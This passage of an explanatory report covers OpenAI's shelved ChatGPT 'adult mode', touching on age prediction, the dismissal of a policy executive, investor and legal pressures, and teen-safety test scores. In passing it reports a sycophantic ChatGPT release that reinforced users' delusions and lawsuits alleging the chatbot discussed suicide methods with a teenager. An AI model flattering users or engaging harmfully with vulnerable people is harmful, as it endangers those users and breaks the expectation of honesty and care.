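Adler attributed the general ban on erotica to concern for users' mental health rather than to the material about children. *Former OpenAI Insider Says It’s Failed Its Users*, by Tangermann, quotes Adler as writing that "It's not that erotica is bad per se". Adler cited "clear warning signs of users' intense emotional attachment to AI chatbots", which made volatile sexual exchanges look risky for people who seemed to be struggling with their mental health. Adler recalled that OpenAI didn't want to be the morality police, but it lacked the tools to manage erotic use safely, so it postponed erotica until it had them.

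Altman and Adler both disliked the idea of OpenAI policing morals, and both thought erotica could be acceptable once the company could handle the risks. But Adler had "major questions" about Altman's claim that OpenAI had dealt with the serious mental health issues, and he asked for proof.

Adler distrusted OpenAI partly because, earlier in 2025, it had released and then withdrawn a version of ChatGPT that reinforced some users' delusions. OpenAI later admitted that it had not tested the model for sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. Adler pointed out that such a test can cost less than ten dollars in computing power. OpenAI's failure to run a cheap test for a known problem gave outsiders little reason to accept its word on a harder one.

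Adler proposed that OpenAI publish regular reports on mental health risks, perhaps every quarter, as YouTube, Meta and Reddit do for other safety data. Adler admitted that such reports are imperfect, but thought they would show the public whether things were improving, and added that laws might be needed too.

The same week, OpenAI published the nearest thing to an answer, *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). The company said it had worked with more than 170 mental health experts and reduced responses that fell short of its desired behaviour by 65 to 80 percent. It also estimated how many users showed signs of psychosis or suicidal thinking. Adler called this a "great first step" but objected that OpenAI had not included rates from earlier months for comparison.

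The 65 to 80 percent reduction reflects how well ChatGPT replies, judged by OpenAI's own standard, while Adler wanted to know whether fewer users were in trouble. Even if the share of users in trouble had fallen, the cause could as easily have been millions of healthy new users as a safer chatbot. Neither measure could show what would happen once ChatGPT began writing erotica for people who had grown attached to it. To find that out, OpenAI would have needed a trial with consenting adults or a careful study of people already having such chats elsewhere.

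The 2021 episode is limited evidence about adult mode. The 30 percent figure comes from a fantasy game, while people also use ChatGPT for homework and spreadsheets. The models have also changed greatly since then, and OpenAI planned to make adult mode opt-in and limit it to adults. The episode is better evidence that the model itself contributed to the problem, because it sometimes introduced the worst material. Five years later, people who spoke to the Financial Times said that OpenAI was still struggling to remove illegal themes from its erotic training material.

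### The dismissal of Ryan Beiermeister

Ryan Beiermeister, then OpenAI's vice president of product policy, opposed adult mode. She was responsible for the rules for using ChatGPT and for enforcing them. According to the Journal's report, cited by the campaign group Demand Progress in *AI Companies Dismiss Safety Warnings in Pursuit of Profits*, she warned that the feature would harm users and that OpenAI's safeguards against child exploitation were not effective enough.

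OpenAI dismissed Beiermeister in early January 2026, after a leave of absence, the Journal reported on 10 February, citing people familiar with the matter. The Currency carries the opening of the article. OpenAI told her that the dismissal was related to sexual discrimination against a male colleague. She denied it, saying, "The allegation that I discriminated against anyone is absolutely false." The colleague had made the accusation himself, according to *OpenAI policy exec who opposed chatbot's "adult mode" reportedly fired* (Ropek, 2026).

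OpenAI said that Beiermeister had "made valuable contributions" and that her departure had nothing to do with any objections she raised. TechRadar called the timing "difficult to ignore". Headlines such as Newser's *OpenAI Fires VP Who Wasn't on Board With 'Adult Mode'* (2026) mention her opposition and her dismissal together, which may lead readers to assume that she was fired for her opposition.

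The timing alone can't establish that. Beiermeister's job was to judge products like adult mode, so she would probably have had a view on it whether or not a colleague complained about her. The public has an accusation, a denial and a company statement about the complaint, but no evidence to show which account is right. The former employee who told the Financial Times about leaving was someone else. Business Today and Engadget both report that this person chose to leave, and Engadget refers to a man.

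Later reporting partly supports her warnings, which can be judged separately from her dismissal. The council objected unanimously in the month she lost her job. According to The Decoder, the Journal also reported in March that OpenAI was having trouble keeping child sexual abuse material out of the erotica, which suggests that her doubts about the safeguards had some basis.

Her dismissal, whatever the reason, removed a senior opponent of adult mode as OpenAI was preparing to launch it. Even if the company's account is true, colleagues who shared her doubts may have become more reluctant to voice them, because they couldn't verify that account any better than outsiders can.

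### What advice without a veto achieved

OpenAI's council did influence the company on other matters. After OpenAI had decided to build parental controls, it consulted individual members about which controls to build first and how to tell parents that a teenager might be in distress. Their advice shaped the tone of those messages.

The members objected to adult mode itself, and for two months their advice had no visible effect. They may have persuaded people inside OpenAI, but no account credits them with any change to the design or schedule. When the company postponed the launch in early March, it cited other priorities and said it still planned to release the feature.

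The advice carried more weight once it became public. OpenAI could not dismiss these eight people as hostile as easily as it could an outside campaigner, because it had chosen them itself and introduced them as leading experts on well-being. Ten days after the Journal posted its article on X, OpenAI put adult mode on hold pending research. Part of that research was on emotional attachment, the subject of the council's first warning.

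The council most likely made it harder to continue with adult mode when others already wanted to stop, but that sequence does not prove that the council caused the halt. The Decoder names investors and employees alongside the advisers, and OpenAI had technical problems and now wanted to concentrate on its core products. OpenAI might also have halted the feature for commercial reasons and cited research as a more dignified explanation.

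The council's influence therefore depended on someone leaking what happened in a private meeting to a newspaper. No council can count on that, and a company may tell its advisers less after a leak.

A veto would have been a stronger safeguard, since the council could have stopped adult mode in January. But it would also have let eight unelected experts decide what hundreds of millions of adults may ask a chatbot to write. A company that had to obey its advisers might also appoint more agreeable ones.

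OpenAI could have given the council's advice more weight without giving it a veto. It could have promised to publish the members' advice on major launches with its own reply, much as Adler wanted it to publish evidence on mental health. The public would then have learned of the objections in January, and OpenAI, which still planned to launch by the end of March, would have had to explain why it was going ahead.

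## Why investors and managers thought it not worth the risk

Some of OpenAI's investors asked why it would risk its reputation for a product with "relatively small upside", two people told the Financial Times, The Next Web reports. These investors had leverage that the Expert Council lacked, because OpenAI wanted their money. It had announced $110 billion of new funding in February 2026 and was seeking another $10 billion, which it expected to secure by the end of March, according to CNBC. The public doesn't know who the objecting investors were, how many there were, or whether any threatened to withhold money.

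Whether the investors and managers were right depends on how much adult mode could have earned and cost. OpenAI has published no estimate of either, but the available figures are enough for a rough one.

### What adult mode might have earned

Altman suggested that erotic content would boost growth and revenue, according to The Decoder's summary of Wall Street Journal reporting. In October 2025, OpenAI was losing more money than it made. Zilan Qian, a fellow at Oxford University's China Policy Lab who studies dating chatbots, thought that ChatGPT earned little from subscriptions and that erotica would bring "quick money" (O'Brien, 2025, *Dating chatbot expert*). A commentator at The Information likewise expected an immediate rise in subscriptions and engagement, but doubted that Altman saw porn as a long-term source of growth.

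In research published that month, Qian also gave the most useful figure on the size of the market, about 29 million active users of chatbots built specifically for romantic or sexual bonding. Her count leaves out Character.AI, a large companion service, and people who use general chatbots such as ChatGPT for the same purpose. O'Brien doesn't explain how recently someone had to use a service to count as active, so the number is best treated as a rough minimum for interest in such chats, not a count of paying customers.

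If one in ten of those 29 million people had taken out a $20-a-month ChatGPT subscription because of adult mode, OpenAI would have gained about $58 million a month. That would have added about 3 percent to the $2 billion a month that OpenAI said in 2026 it was taking in, according to *科技股拖累大盘，OpenAI或将IPO推迟至2027年* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of a New York Times report. If all 29 million had subscribed, the increase would have been 29 percent, but that is hardly realistic, since many of them already had a service they liked.

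The people Qian left out could make the market much larger. But those who already paid for ChatGPT and coaxed it into role-play would have brought in no new subscription money, though adult mode might have stopped some of them from leaving. Keeping users mattered to OpenAI. ChatGPT's user count had stalled at around 900 million by June 2026, 杨 reports, surprising investors who had expected it to pass a billion easily.

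Gizmodo mentioned much larger estimates, of close to $200 billion for the porn industry, without naming the analysts or their method. That figure covers the entire industry, so it helps little in estimating what a chatbot's text-only setting would earn.

Erotica would also have cost OpenAI money, because every reply uses computing power and free users could role-play for hours without paying. Adverts, which the company was testing in ChatGPT, could have covered some of that cost, but many brands would probably not have wanted theirs beside an erotic scene.

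The founders of Civitai, a platform for AI-generated art, allowed sexual images from the start and saw a lot of interest, O'Brien reports. In 2025, under pressure from credit card processors and a new American law against non-consensual images, the platform stopped users from making fake pictures of real people, and engagement dropped. Adult mode would have avoided the problem of fake pictures because it was to produce only text, but the case shows that a company selling sexual content depends on payment firms that may object to it.

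Investors were less interested in quick money than Altman might have been. They had just valued OpenAI at $730 billion, on 2025 revenue of $13.1 billion, which makes sense only if they expected enormous profits years later. OpenAI had also estimated its computing commitments at about $665 billion through 2030, CNBC reports. A few hundred million dollars a year from erotica would have been small compared with either sum. Investors preferred a plan to combine ChatGPT with coding assistants in a "super app" for businesses, according to The Next Web's account of the Financial Times report.

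### The lawsuits

By March 2026 OpenAI faced at least eight lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to users' deaths. Matt and Maria Raine filed the best known in August 2025, over the death of their 16-year-old son Adam that April. According to The Next Web, they allege that the chatbot discussed suicide methods with him more than 200 times. CNBC describes their case as the first wrongful-death suit against the company.

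During its funding round, OpenAI told potential investors about these cases in a financial document, which CNBC saw and reported on 23 March. In a long section on risks, OpenAI wrote that users or their relatives had filed at least 14 suits in California courts, blaming its products for "mental illness leading to suicide, death or other injury". The suits include injuries other than death, so the number is consistent with the eight deaths. The company added that it was reviewing the cases in light of its "industry-leading safeguards" and the complex causes of mental illness.

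The Next Web called the suits "among the top risks" in the document. CNBC gave more prominence to OpenAI's dependence on Microsoft for much of its funding and computing power, and also mentioned a possible chip shortage and the litigation with Elon Musk. Companies list risks partly to protect themselves from later claims that they misled investors, so the list doesn't prove that managers expected to lose these cases. Still, three days before the halt became public, people deciding whether to invest had a written warning about harm to users.

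None of these suits was about adult mode, which OpenAI never released, but the feature could have made future cases harder to defend. A bereaved family's lawyer would want to show that the company could have foreseen the harm, and the council's unanimous warning in January, which the Journal later made public, would be strong evidence of that.

Regulators and customers were probably a greater concern than the fourteen lawsuits, which alone would be unlikely to ruin a company that had just raised $110 billion. The US Federal Trade Commission had opened an inquiry into how chatbots from OpenAI and other companies could affect children and teenagers, according to an AFP report on INQUIRER.net. TechSpot linked the investors' worries to the scandal over sexualised images made with Grok, the chatbot from Musk's company xAI. A large company might also hesitate to give its employees a product known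 for erotica, even if it could switch adult mode off.

Later events made the investors' caution look more reasonable. In June 2026, several states subpoenaed OpenAI as part of an investigation into the safety of ChatGPT's users. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm*, reports that the company promised to respond "constructively". The investigation came too late to explain the halt, and OpenAI faced it without ever having released adult mode, but it is the kind of trouble the investors would have had in mind.

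### "Side quests" and the closure of Sora

While investors were questioning adult mode, OpenAI's managers were looking for projects to cut. Fidji Simo, who had told reporters in December that it would launch in the first quarter, told a company-wide meeting that OpenAI could not miss its moment "because we are distracted by side quests". She wanted the company to "nail productivity", above all for business customers, and called rival Anthropic's recent gains a "wake-up call". Quartz's *OpenAI's top executives are shifting focus toward coding and enterprise* quotes the speech from the Wall Street Journal. Simo probably spoke in the week of 9 March, because Peers, in *OpenAI, Musk and Focus*, places the speech in the week before the news broke on a Monday night, almost certainly 16 March.

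Altman and OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, were still deciding which projects mattered least, and Simo said employees would find out within weeks. OpenAI then announced that it would merge the ChatGPT desktop app, its coding tool Codex and its web browser, Atlas, into one super app. TechSpot reports that the company also planned to roughly double its workforce to about 8,000 people.

OpenAI cut Sora first. It had released the video generator as a separate app in September 2025, and it announced the closure on 24 March 2026. PetaPixel's *OpenAI Kills Sora and Loses Disney’s $1B Investment* (2026) cites a Journal report that Altman told staff the company would shut down its products based on video models and would not add video to ChatGPT. Some employees had been surprised that the project took so many resources when demand seemed limited. TheWrap reports that OpenAI wanted to move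 its computing power and leading staff to productivity tools.

Closing Sora also ended a partnership with Disney. In December 2025, Disney had agreed to license more than 200 characters for Sora and take a $1 billion stake in OpenAI. OpenAI was to pay for the licence in stock warrants, which are rights to buy shares later, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Discontinues Support for Sora, Winds Down Disney Deal* (2026). Cartoon Brew's *OpenAI Shutters GenAI Video Platform Sora, Derailing Its $1B Disney Partnership* reports that the companies had not finalised the deal and no money had changed hands. OpenAI lost a promised investment worth less than 1 percent of what it had just raised.

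Adult mode was easier to give up than Sora. It had not been released, so it had no users, and no known contract depended on it. If managers were willing to close a working product and lose Disney, they had little reason to keep a setting that investors disliked and advisers had opposed.

But shelving adult mode would have saved less than cutting video. Video takes a great deal of computing power, whereas erotic text would have come from much the same systems as the rest of ChatGPT. Dropping the feature would mainly have freed up the people training and testing it and the managers who had to defend it. OpenAI was planning to hire thousands of people, so it could probably have kept a small team on the project if it had still wanted the product.

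OpenAI didn't apply its new focus to everything. On 2 April, a week after the halt, Simo announced that the company was buying TBPN, a talk show. Axios' *OpenAI reshuffles as top execs step back for health reasons* (2026) also mentions the purchase. A talk show has even less to do with coding tools than an erotic chatbot does, so "focus" doesn't fully explain which projects OpenAI pursued and which it dropped.

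The shift towards business brought in customers. By June, OpenAI said more than five million people used Codex every week, 杨 reports. That suggests why managers thought their time was better spent elsewhere, though it doesn't show that adult mode would have got in the way.

### The stock-market listing

Reports at the time linked these cuts to a possible initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares on a stock exchange. In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief had said the company was not yet working towards one, according to a Journal headline that Senator Elizabeth Warren cited in a letter to OpenAI. By the week of the halt, the Journal reported that OpenAI might list as soon as the fourth quarter of 2026.

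Listing its shares gives a company more reason to avoid scandal, because it must describe its risks publicly and investors can then sell on bad news. TechRadar's *‘This was never just about sex’* argued that once a company starts to see itself as a future public company, "its tolerance for weirdness tends to plummet". This is a commentator's opinion, and no one has shown that OpenAI's bankers or lawyers asked it to drop adult mode. But the argument is plausible, because OpenAI was already describing its lawsuits to investors in a document that looked like a prospectus.

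OpenAI announced on 8 June 2026 that it had filed confidential paperwork with the US Securities and Exchange Commission for a stock-market listing. The company said it made the filing public because it expected the news to leak, AsiaOne's *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026) reports. CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* put the company's valuation at $852 billion, roughly its $730 billion valuation in February plus the new investment.

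Before the month was over, OpenAI was leaning towards waiting until 2027 to go public. Shares in SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, had fallen sharply after it listed, and OpenAI's advisers warned that small investors might not be enthusiastic. They told Altman he could list sooner at a lower price or wait for a valuation of $1 trillion. In 杨's summary, someone who had discussed it with Altman said he called the trillion "non-negotiable". Dina (2026), in *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn*, also attributes the possible delay to that target.

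In September, Altman gave a different reason for delaying the IPO. "I would say not 2026," he told Fortune's editor-in-chief, adding that "everything happening with safety" made the timing ill-advised. A researcher had just resigned from Anthropic with a public warning about reckless AI development. Garfinkle (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*, took the safety fears seriously but wondered whether they were easier to talk about than present concerns. The reasons reported in June were about price, and both accounts may be true. In early December 2026, OpenAI was still privately owned. It had filed confidential papers for a listing but had announced no date.

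### Three explanations of the halt

OpenAI may have halted adult mode because of the safety objections, because it could not get the feature to work, or because it had more profitable things to do. The evidence would look somewhat different in each case.

| Main cause | What we would expect | Dated facts that fit |
|---|---|---|
| Safety objections | OpenAI stops after a serious warning and asks for evidence about harm | Ten days after the Journal's post about the council's warning, OpenAI halts the feature and promises research |
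| Technical failure | OpenAI misses deadlines, reports problems and stops when it cannot fix them | In December 2025 it delays the launch to improve age prediction; in March unnamed people describe training difficulties |
| Commercial focus | OpenAI drops adult mode along with unrelated projects during a change of strategy | Simo attacks "side quests" around the week of 9 March; Sora closes on 24 March and the halt follows on 26 March |

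The timing suggests that safety concerns alone don't explain the decision. OpenAI was still promising the feature in mid-March, despite the council's warning in January. Publicity may have given the warning more weight, but in that case OpenAI was also responding to the damage to its reputation, which is what worried the investors.

The technical explanation fits the long delay better than the sudden halt. No one has reported a failed test or a missed target between the middle of March and the 26th, although OpenAI would have had little reason to announce one. The company had defended its age prediction as meeting industry standards just days before the halt. If weak age checks had been the main obstacle, the improvements OpenAI made later in the year should have brought the feature closer to release, yet it stayed on hold. Difficulty training the model could still have been decisive, since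 the public knows much less about OpenAI's progress on that.

Commercial focus best explains why the halt came that week. Simo had said that the review of lower-priority work would produce decisions within weeks, and both Sora and adult mode ended soon afterwards. It also explains how OpenAI could still promise the feature in mid-March, after her speech, if the review had not yet reached it. But when OpenAI postponed adult mode in early March, the "higher priority" work it named was making ChatGPT more intelligent and personal for ordinary users, rather than selling coding tools to businesses. And if OpenAI had only wanted to save effort, it could have postponed the launch again without promising long-term research into emotional attachment.

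The most likely account combines the three. The change of strategy determined when OpenAI stopped, while the safety and technical problems made adult mode easy to give up. If the feature had been safe, working and nearly finished, dropping it would have saved little, and Altman would have had a reason to keep a popular promise. OpenAI seems to have been looking for quick growth in October, and in January it was preparing to launch the feature despite the objections. It might have done so if quick growth had still been its aim in March.

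This remains an inference because the three causes are hard to separate. A safety problem becomes a commercial one when families sue or customers leave, and a technical problem becomes a safety problem if the chatbot writes illegal scenes or lets teenagers in. An investor who complained about OpenAI's reputation may therefore have been worried about the same thing as a psychologist on the council. The dates don't help much in separating the causes either, because the Journal's article, Simo's speech, the report on the investor document and the end of Sora all fell within about two weeks.

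The people describing the decision also had reasons to favour particular explanations. For example, an employee who opposed adult mode may prefer to believe that the objections led to the halt. That employee might not be lying, since people can support the same decision for different reasons.

Internal emails or minutes, which lawsuits sometimes make public, could settle the question. If OpenAI released adult mode soon after a successful listing, without publishing any research, commercial timing would look like the main reason for the halt. Its stated reason would be easier to believe if it published the studies first and followed their findings, even if that reduced revenue.

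## Whether minors could be kept out

OpenAI postponed adult mode in December 2025 because it wanted better age prediction, and a month later the Expert Council warned that minors would get access anyway. ChatGPT starts from the age a user gives at signup and then looks for signs that it is false. OpenAI estimates ages but does not generally verify them, according to *Meet OpenAI’s ChatGPT for Teens, which doesn’t talk about sex or suicide* (Ortutay, 2026).

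### How ChatGPT estimates a user's age

Someone who gives an age between 13 and 17 automatically gets the teen experience, a version of ChatGPT with stricter limits. Age prediction matters most for people who say they are older. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists four signals: how long the account has existed, the times of day its owner is active, patterns of use over time, and the age the owner gave. OpenAI's help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT* adds the general topics of conversation.

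No single signal is strong evidence of a user's age. Someone who asks about quadratic equations at four in the afternoon and is never online during lessons may be 15 or a maths teacher. Several weeks of activity are more informative than a single evening.

OpenAI has not published how its software combines the signals. Software of this kind normally learns from accounts whose users' ages the company already knows. It finds patterns that are more common among minors and uses them to score every other account by how likely its user is to be under 18. The developer then picks a threshold and treats everyone who scores above it as a minor.

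OpenAI's policy of putting doubtful cases in the under-18 group implies a low threshold for classifying a user as a minor. But OpenAI can hardly apply the policy to every new account, because new accounts have no history and all new adult customers would at first be treated as minors. The age that users give must therefore count for a lot in the first days, which helps anyone who lies about it.

A later age estimate can also move an adult's account into the teen experience. The account keeps working, and the owner receives an email and a prompt to verify their age. Persona asks for a live selfie, a government ID or both, depending on the country. If the user uploads an ID, Persona reads the date of birth and compares the photo with the selfie.

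Once Persona has confirmed an adult's age, OpenAI stops running age prediction on that account. This protects the adult from being misclassified again, but it also means that age prediction will not detect a teenager who later borrows a parent's verified account.

### Missed minors and misflagged adults

Age prediction software can mistake a user under 18 for an adult, or an adult for a minor. In adult mode, a minor classified as an adult might have been able to get erotica, while an adult classified as a minor would have been denied erotica and some other mature material until they proved their age.

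If OpenAI moves the threshold to misclassify fewer minors as adults, it will misclassify more adults as minors, and vice versa. The table shows a hypothetical group of 900 users, 100 minors and 800 adults, roughly the mix that press reports implied for ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users in March 2026. The software scores each user from 0 to 100. The numbers are invented, except for the middle row's figure of 12 missed minors in every 100, which comes from the Wall Street Journal.

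| Score at which a user counts as a minor | Missed minors (of 100) | Misflagged adults (of 800) | Adults as a share of the under-18 group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 or more | 25 | 8 | 10% |
| 50 or more | 12 | 40 | 31% |
| 30 or more | 5 | 120 | 56% |

Lowering the threshold from 50 to 30 catches seven more minors and wrongly flags 80 more adults. More than half the people flagged as under 18 are then adults. The scores of minors and adults overlap because a 17-year-old and an 18-year-old in the same class use a chatbot in much the same way. Better software can reduce both errors by separating the scores more clearly, but the developer still has to choose a threshold.

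Adults outnumber minors on ChatGPT by about eight to one, so small changes in the rate at which OpenAI misflags adults as minors affect many people. Misflagging one more adult in a hundred would put about eight million more in the under-18 group. OpenAI has commercial reasons to avoid that, because it shows no adverts to users it believes are under 18, and a paying customer who is treated as a child may leave.

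Some adults were annoyed as soon as the rollout began. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports that "more than a few" adult subscribers were placed in the teen experience in January 2026, and that the same problem had appeared in tests a couple of months earlier. It suggests that new accounts, late-night use and questions on teenage subjects could each cause a misclassification. These complaints show that the error happens, but not how often, because adults whom the software classified correctly had no reason to complain.

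Judging age prediction requires knowing both the share of minors it misses and the share of adults it wrongly flags as minors, because a company could miss no minors by classifying everyone as one. If OpenAI's software missed 12 percent of minors and misflagged 1 percent of adults, it would be far better than software that missed 12 percent and misflagged 20 percent. When OpenAI launched its teen version of ChatGPT in August 2026, it had still not said how accurate age prediction had been in testing, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens and will auto-enrol under-18s*.

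### What the 12 percent figure means

The Wall Street Journal reported in March 2026 that OpenAI's age-prediction system had at one point classified about 12 percent of minors as adults. The Financial Times later gave an error rate above 10 percent. Both figures may come from the same internal test, so the second does not necessarily confirm the first.

Some retellings omit the words "at one point," which matter because OpenAI was constantly changing the software. Keegan, in *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT’s planned “adult mode” caused concern within OpenAI*, gives the rate as 12 percent without that qualification. The public does not know when or in which countries OpenAI measured the rate, or whether it later used the same threshold.

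The rate is also difficult to measure. To count the minors its software misses, OpenAI needs a group of users it knows from another source to be under 18. Teenagers who gave their real age are the easiest to find, but they may behave differently from those who lied. If some accounts labelled "adult" in the data belong to teenagers, the software learns from wrong examples and its measured accuracy is wrong too.

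About 100 million people under 18 were using ChatGPT each week, according to press reports at the time. Twelve percent of 100 million is 12 million, and even a rate of 10 percent would mean 10 million missed minors. This is an estimate of how many minors ChatGPT might have treated as adults in a week. To estimate how many would have reached erotica, we need two more numbers:

minors reaching adult mode = minors using ChatGPT × share missed × share who switch it on × share who pass any further check

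The figure of 12 million missed minors is not a forecast of how many would have read erotica. If 5 percent of them had switched adult mode on and there was no further check, 600,000 would have had access. If a proof-of-age check had then stopped nine in ten of those, 60,000 would have got through. Both rates are made up, and nobody outside OpenAI has better ones, since the feature never launched.

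The average error rate may also understate the problem. Teenagers who want erotica have a reason to claim to be adults, and may avoid mentioning school once they learn that it can affect the age estimate. The error rate among them could be well above 12 percent. Children under 13 are not allowed to use ChatGPT, so those with an account must have lied about their age or be using someone else's.

The average also doesn't show how old the missed minors are. Age prediction probably has the most trouble with 17-year-olds, since they are most like adults. Many parents would worry less about 12 million missed minors who were nearly all 17 than about a smaller number that included many 13-year-olds.

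If OpenAI mistook a minor for an adult in early 2026, ChatGPT still declined explicit requests. Adult mode would have made that mistake more serious by giving the minor access to erotica, so an error rate that OpenAI could defend for ordinary ChatGPT might have been too high for adult mode.

### Whether adult mode would have required proof

The effect of these misses depends on whether everyone had to prove their age before switching on adult mode, and the reports conflict on this. Altman's phrase "verified adults" implies that everyone did, but Keegan, summarising the Journal, writes that flaws in age estimation made it likely that minors would get access. That follows only if many users could switch it on based on the estimate alone.

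OpenAI's conduct suggests the same thing. It held back the feature in December to improve age prediction, which would have mattered much less if every user had to show a selfie or an ID. When the Journal published the 12 percent figure, the company defended the software as meeting industry standards. No account of its response mentions a second check for minors the software missed, which would have been a much stronger defense. When OpenAI announced age prediction in January, it also wrote that the software "enables us to treat adults like adults", the phrase Altman had used for adult mode.

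OpenAI most likely planned to let most adults in based on its age prediction and ask for proof of age from those it had classified as minors. This is an inference from what OpenAI did, and the company never confirmed it. OpenAI may not have settled on a plan by March, and it could have chosen different rules for different countries.

ChatGPT's present settings would have needed some changes to support proof of age from every user. As of late 2026, the option to verify age does not appear for accounts that OpenAI already classifies as adult, and its availability varies by account. Those limits are easy to remove, so they are weak evidence of whether a stricter adult mode was technically possible.

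### What proof of age would cost

Some adults don't want to send a photograph of their face to a company they have never heard of. "If [OpenAI] ask me for a selfie, I'll cancel my subscription," one user wrote on Reddit, according to TechRadar. Others suspected OpenAI would train its models on the pictures, which the company denied.

Persona deletes the selfie or ID within seven days. OpenAI never sees either, but it does receive the user's date of birth or an estimate of their age, which is more than the simple yes or no that TechRadar described in January. A thief could still copy an ID before Persona deletes it. In October 2025, the chat service Discord disclosed that hackers had accessed ID photos of about 70,000 users through an outside company that handled its customer support.

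Adult mode would have made the privacy problem worse, because the account would have held a confirmed age and a record of the user's sexual fantasies. Deleting the ID does not delete the chats, and many accounts already include a name, an email address and a payment card. An adult who accepts an age check to buy wine might reasonably refuse one to use adult mode.

Requiring proof of age also excludes some adults. An ID must be valid and government-issued, with a clear photo, full name and date of birth. Adults without one must rely on a selfie, which may not be enough where Persona requires both. People who cannot take a selfie can use an ID instead in most countries.

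A selfie without an ID provides only another estimate of the user's age, this one based on their face. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government laboratory, published an evaluation of software that estimates age from faces in May 2024. It tested six developers' programs on about 11.5 million photographs from government files, including visa pictures, police mugshots and images from border crossings. On visa photos, the most accurate program was wrong by 3.1 years on average, compared with 4.3 years for the best one in a test a decade earlier. Errors were almost always larger for women's faces than for men's. NIST has since tested newer programs, and these figures don't describe the software that Persona uses for OpenAI.

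An average error of three years is a serious problem when the legal cutoff is an exact age. As a rough illustration, suppose that the errors follow a bell curve, have the same spread at every age and are as likely to be too high as too low. About 45 percent of 17-year-olds would then appear to be 18 or over. If the service instead required people to look at least 25, only about 3 percent of 17-year-olds would pass, but about three-quarters of 22-year-olds would need to show ID. British shops take the same approach to alcohol sales, asking anyone who looks under 25 for proof of age.

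Matching a live selfie to an ID is harder to cheat, because a teenager can't just upload a parent's driving licence. Where Persona accepts a selfie alone, a teenager could have an older brother take it. A teenager who knows the password to a parent's verified account doesn't need to fool Persona. OpenAI could have reduced that risk by asking for a new selfie from time to time, though this would have somewhat annoyed adults using their own accounts.

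### What the law required

The US Supreme Court gave states more freedom to demand age checks for sexual material four months before Altman's announcement. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, decided on 27 June 2025, it upheld a 2023 Texas law 6–3. The law applies to commercial websites on which more than a third of the material is sexual and harmful to minors. These sites must check that visitors are at least 18, for example with a government ID or transaction data such as mortgage or employment records. Texas can fine a site up to $10,000 a day for violations, and up to $250,000 more if minors get access as a result.

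The justices disagreed mainly over how strictly a court should examine such a law. Adults have a constitutional right to see most of this material, and an age check makes it harder for them to see it. Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for the majority, treated that burden as incidental to keeping the material from children, who have no right to it. The law therefore had to pass only "intermediate scrutiny", which requires a law to serve an important public interest without burdening much more speech than necessary. Justice Elena Kagan argued in dissent that the law directly burdened speech protected for adults. She would have required Texas to show that no less restrictive measure would work as well.

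The ruling made laws requiring age checks much more likely to survive, though it did not itself oblige any company to check ages. The Court noted that at least 21 other states had similar laws. Most follow Louisiana, which passed the first in 2022 and also set its threshold at a third. Kansas set its threshold at a quarter. Laws that took effect in Wyoming and South Dakota in July 2025 have no such threshold and can apply to sites with a small amount of sexual material.

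These thresholds are hard to apply to a chatbot. A state can work out what share of a website's pages or videos is pornographic, but ChatGPT writes its answers on request, so the state would have to decide whether to count messages, words or users. By any of these measures, erotica would almost certainly have stayed far below a third. Zilan Qian estimated that dating chatbots had 29 million users. Even if all of them had moved to ChatGPT, they would have made up about 3 percent of its users.

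The design of adult mode therefore affected which laws applied to it. A separate erotic app from OpenAI would easily have exceeded the one-third threshold, but a setting inside a general chatbot very probably would not. Wyoming and South Dakota were the states where adult mode was most likely to be covered anyway. Being text-only might not have exempted it there, because American courts have long accepted that words alone can be obscene. OpenAI might have had to ask users in those states for proof of age or leave the feature off.

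The lack of pictures mattered more in Britain, where the Online Safety Act 2023 requires services that publish pornography to use "highly effective" age checks. Having users tick a box to say they are 18 does not count. Ofcom, the regulator, told AI companies in November 2024 that the requirement also covers tools that can generate pornographic material. But the Act as Parliament passed it excludes pornographic content that consists only of text, so these duties would have applied to an adult mode with images but not to a text-only one. OpenAI has not said that this influenced its decision to start with text.

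In most places, the law on pornography would have left OpenAI to decide how carefully to check users' ages. Some states have since passed separate laws on companion chatbots. Whether those laws cover a service depends on how its chatbot relates to users rather than on how much sexual material it contains.

### ChatGPT for Teens and its tests

OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens on 18 August 2026 as a set of limits, prompts and classifiers within ordinary ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes study tools, break reminders and alerts for parents. ChatGPT must refuse first-person sexual role-play with users under 18, even if it is not explicit.

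Earlier that month, OpenAI had published its first scores on tests of how its models treat users under 18. The tests use difficult examples based on real conversations, including attempts to get around the rules. The table compares ChatGPT's previous default model with the two that replaced it on 6 August by the share of responses that followed the rules, using figures from OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026).

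| Subject | GPT-5.5 Instant (June) | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 96.2% | 97.1% | 98.4% |
| Self-harm | 97.7% | 98.7% | 97.7% |
| Emotional reliance | 93.7% | 92.1% | 92.7% |
| Gore | 83.2% | 87.2% | 86.7% |
| Age-restricted goods and dangerous challenges | 72.5% | 86.5% | 85.7% |
| Eating disorders | 63.5% | 80.8% | 81.0% |

Sexual content is one of the better results, though GPT-5.6 Sol still broke the rules in about 3 of every 100 of these hard cases. OpenAI warns that the scores do not measure how often such failures happen in ordinary use. It found no statistically significant difference between the old and new models, even where the score rose by 17 points, which suggests that the test sets were small.

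GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September, did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on all six subjects, including sexual content, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The biggest gains were again in eating disorders and in age-restricted goods and dangerous challenges. OpenAI had built the training on under-18 rules into Astra's main post-training, the stage that shapes a model's behaviour after it has learned from text. The company has kept a section on users under 18 in its later safety reports, including *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), published on 7 October.

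OpenAI ran Astra's tests with the under-18 protections switched on, so they measure how the model behaves once ChatGPT is treating someone as a minor. Even a perfect score would not show that minors whom age prediction missed were protected.

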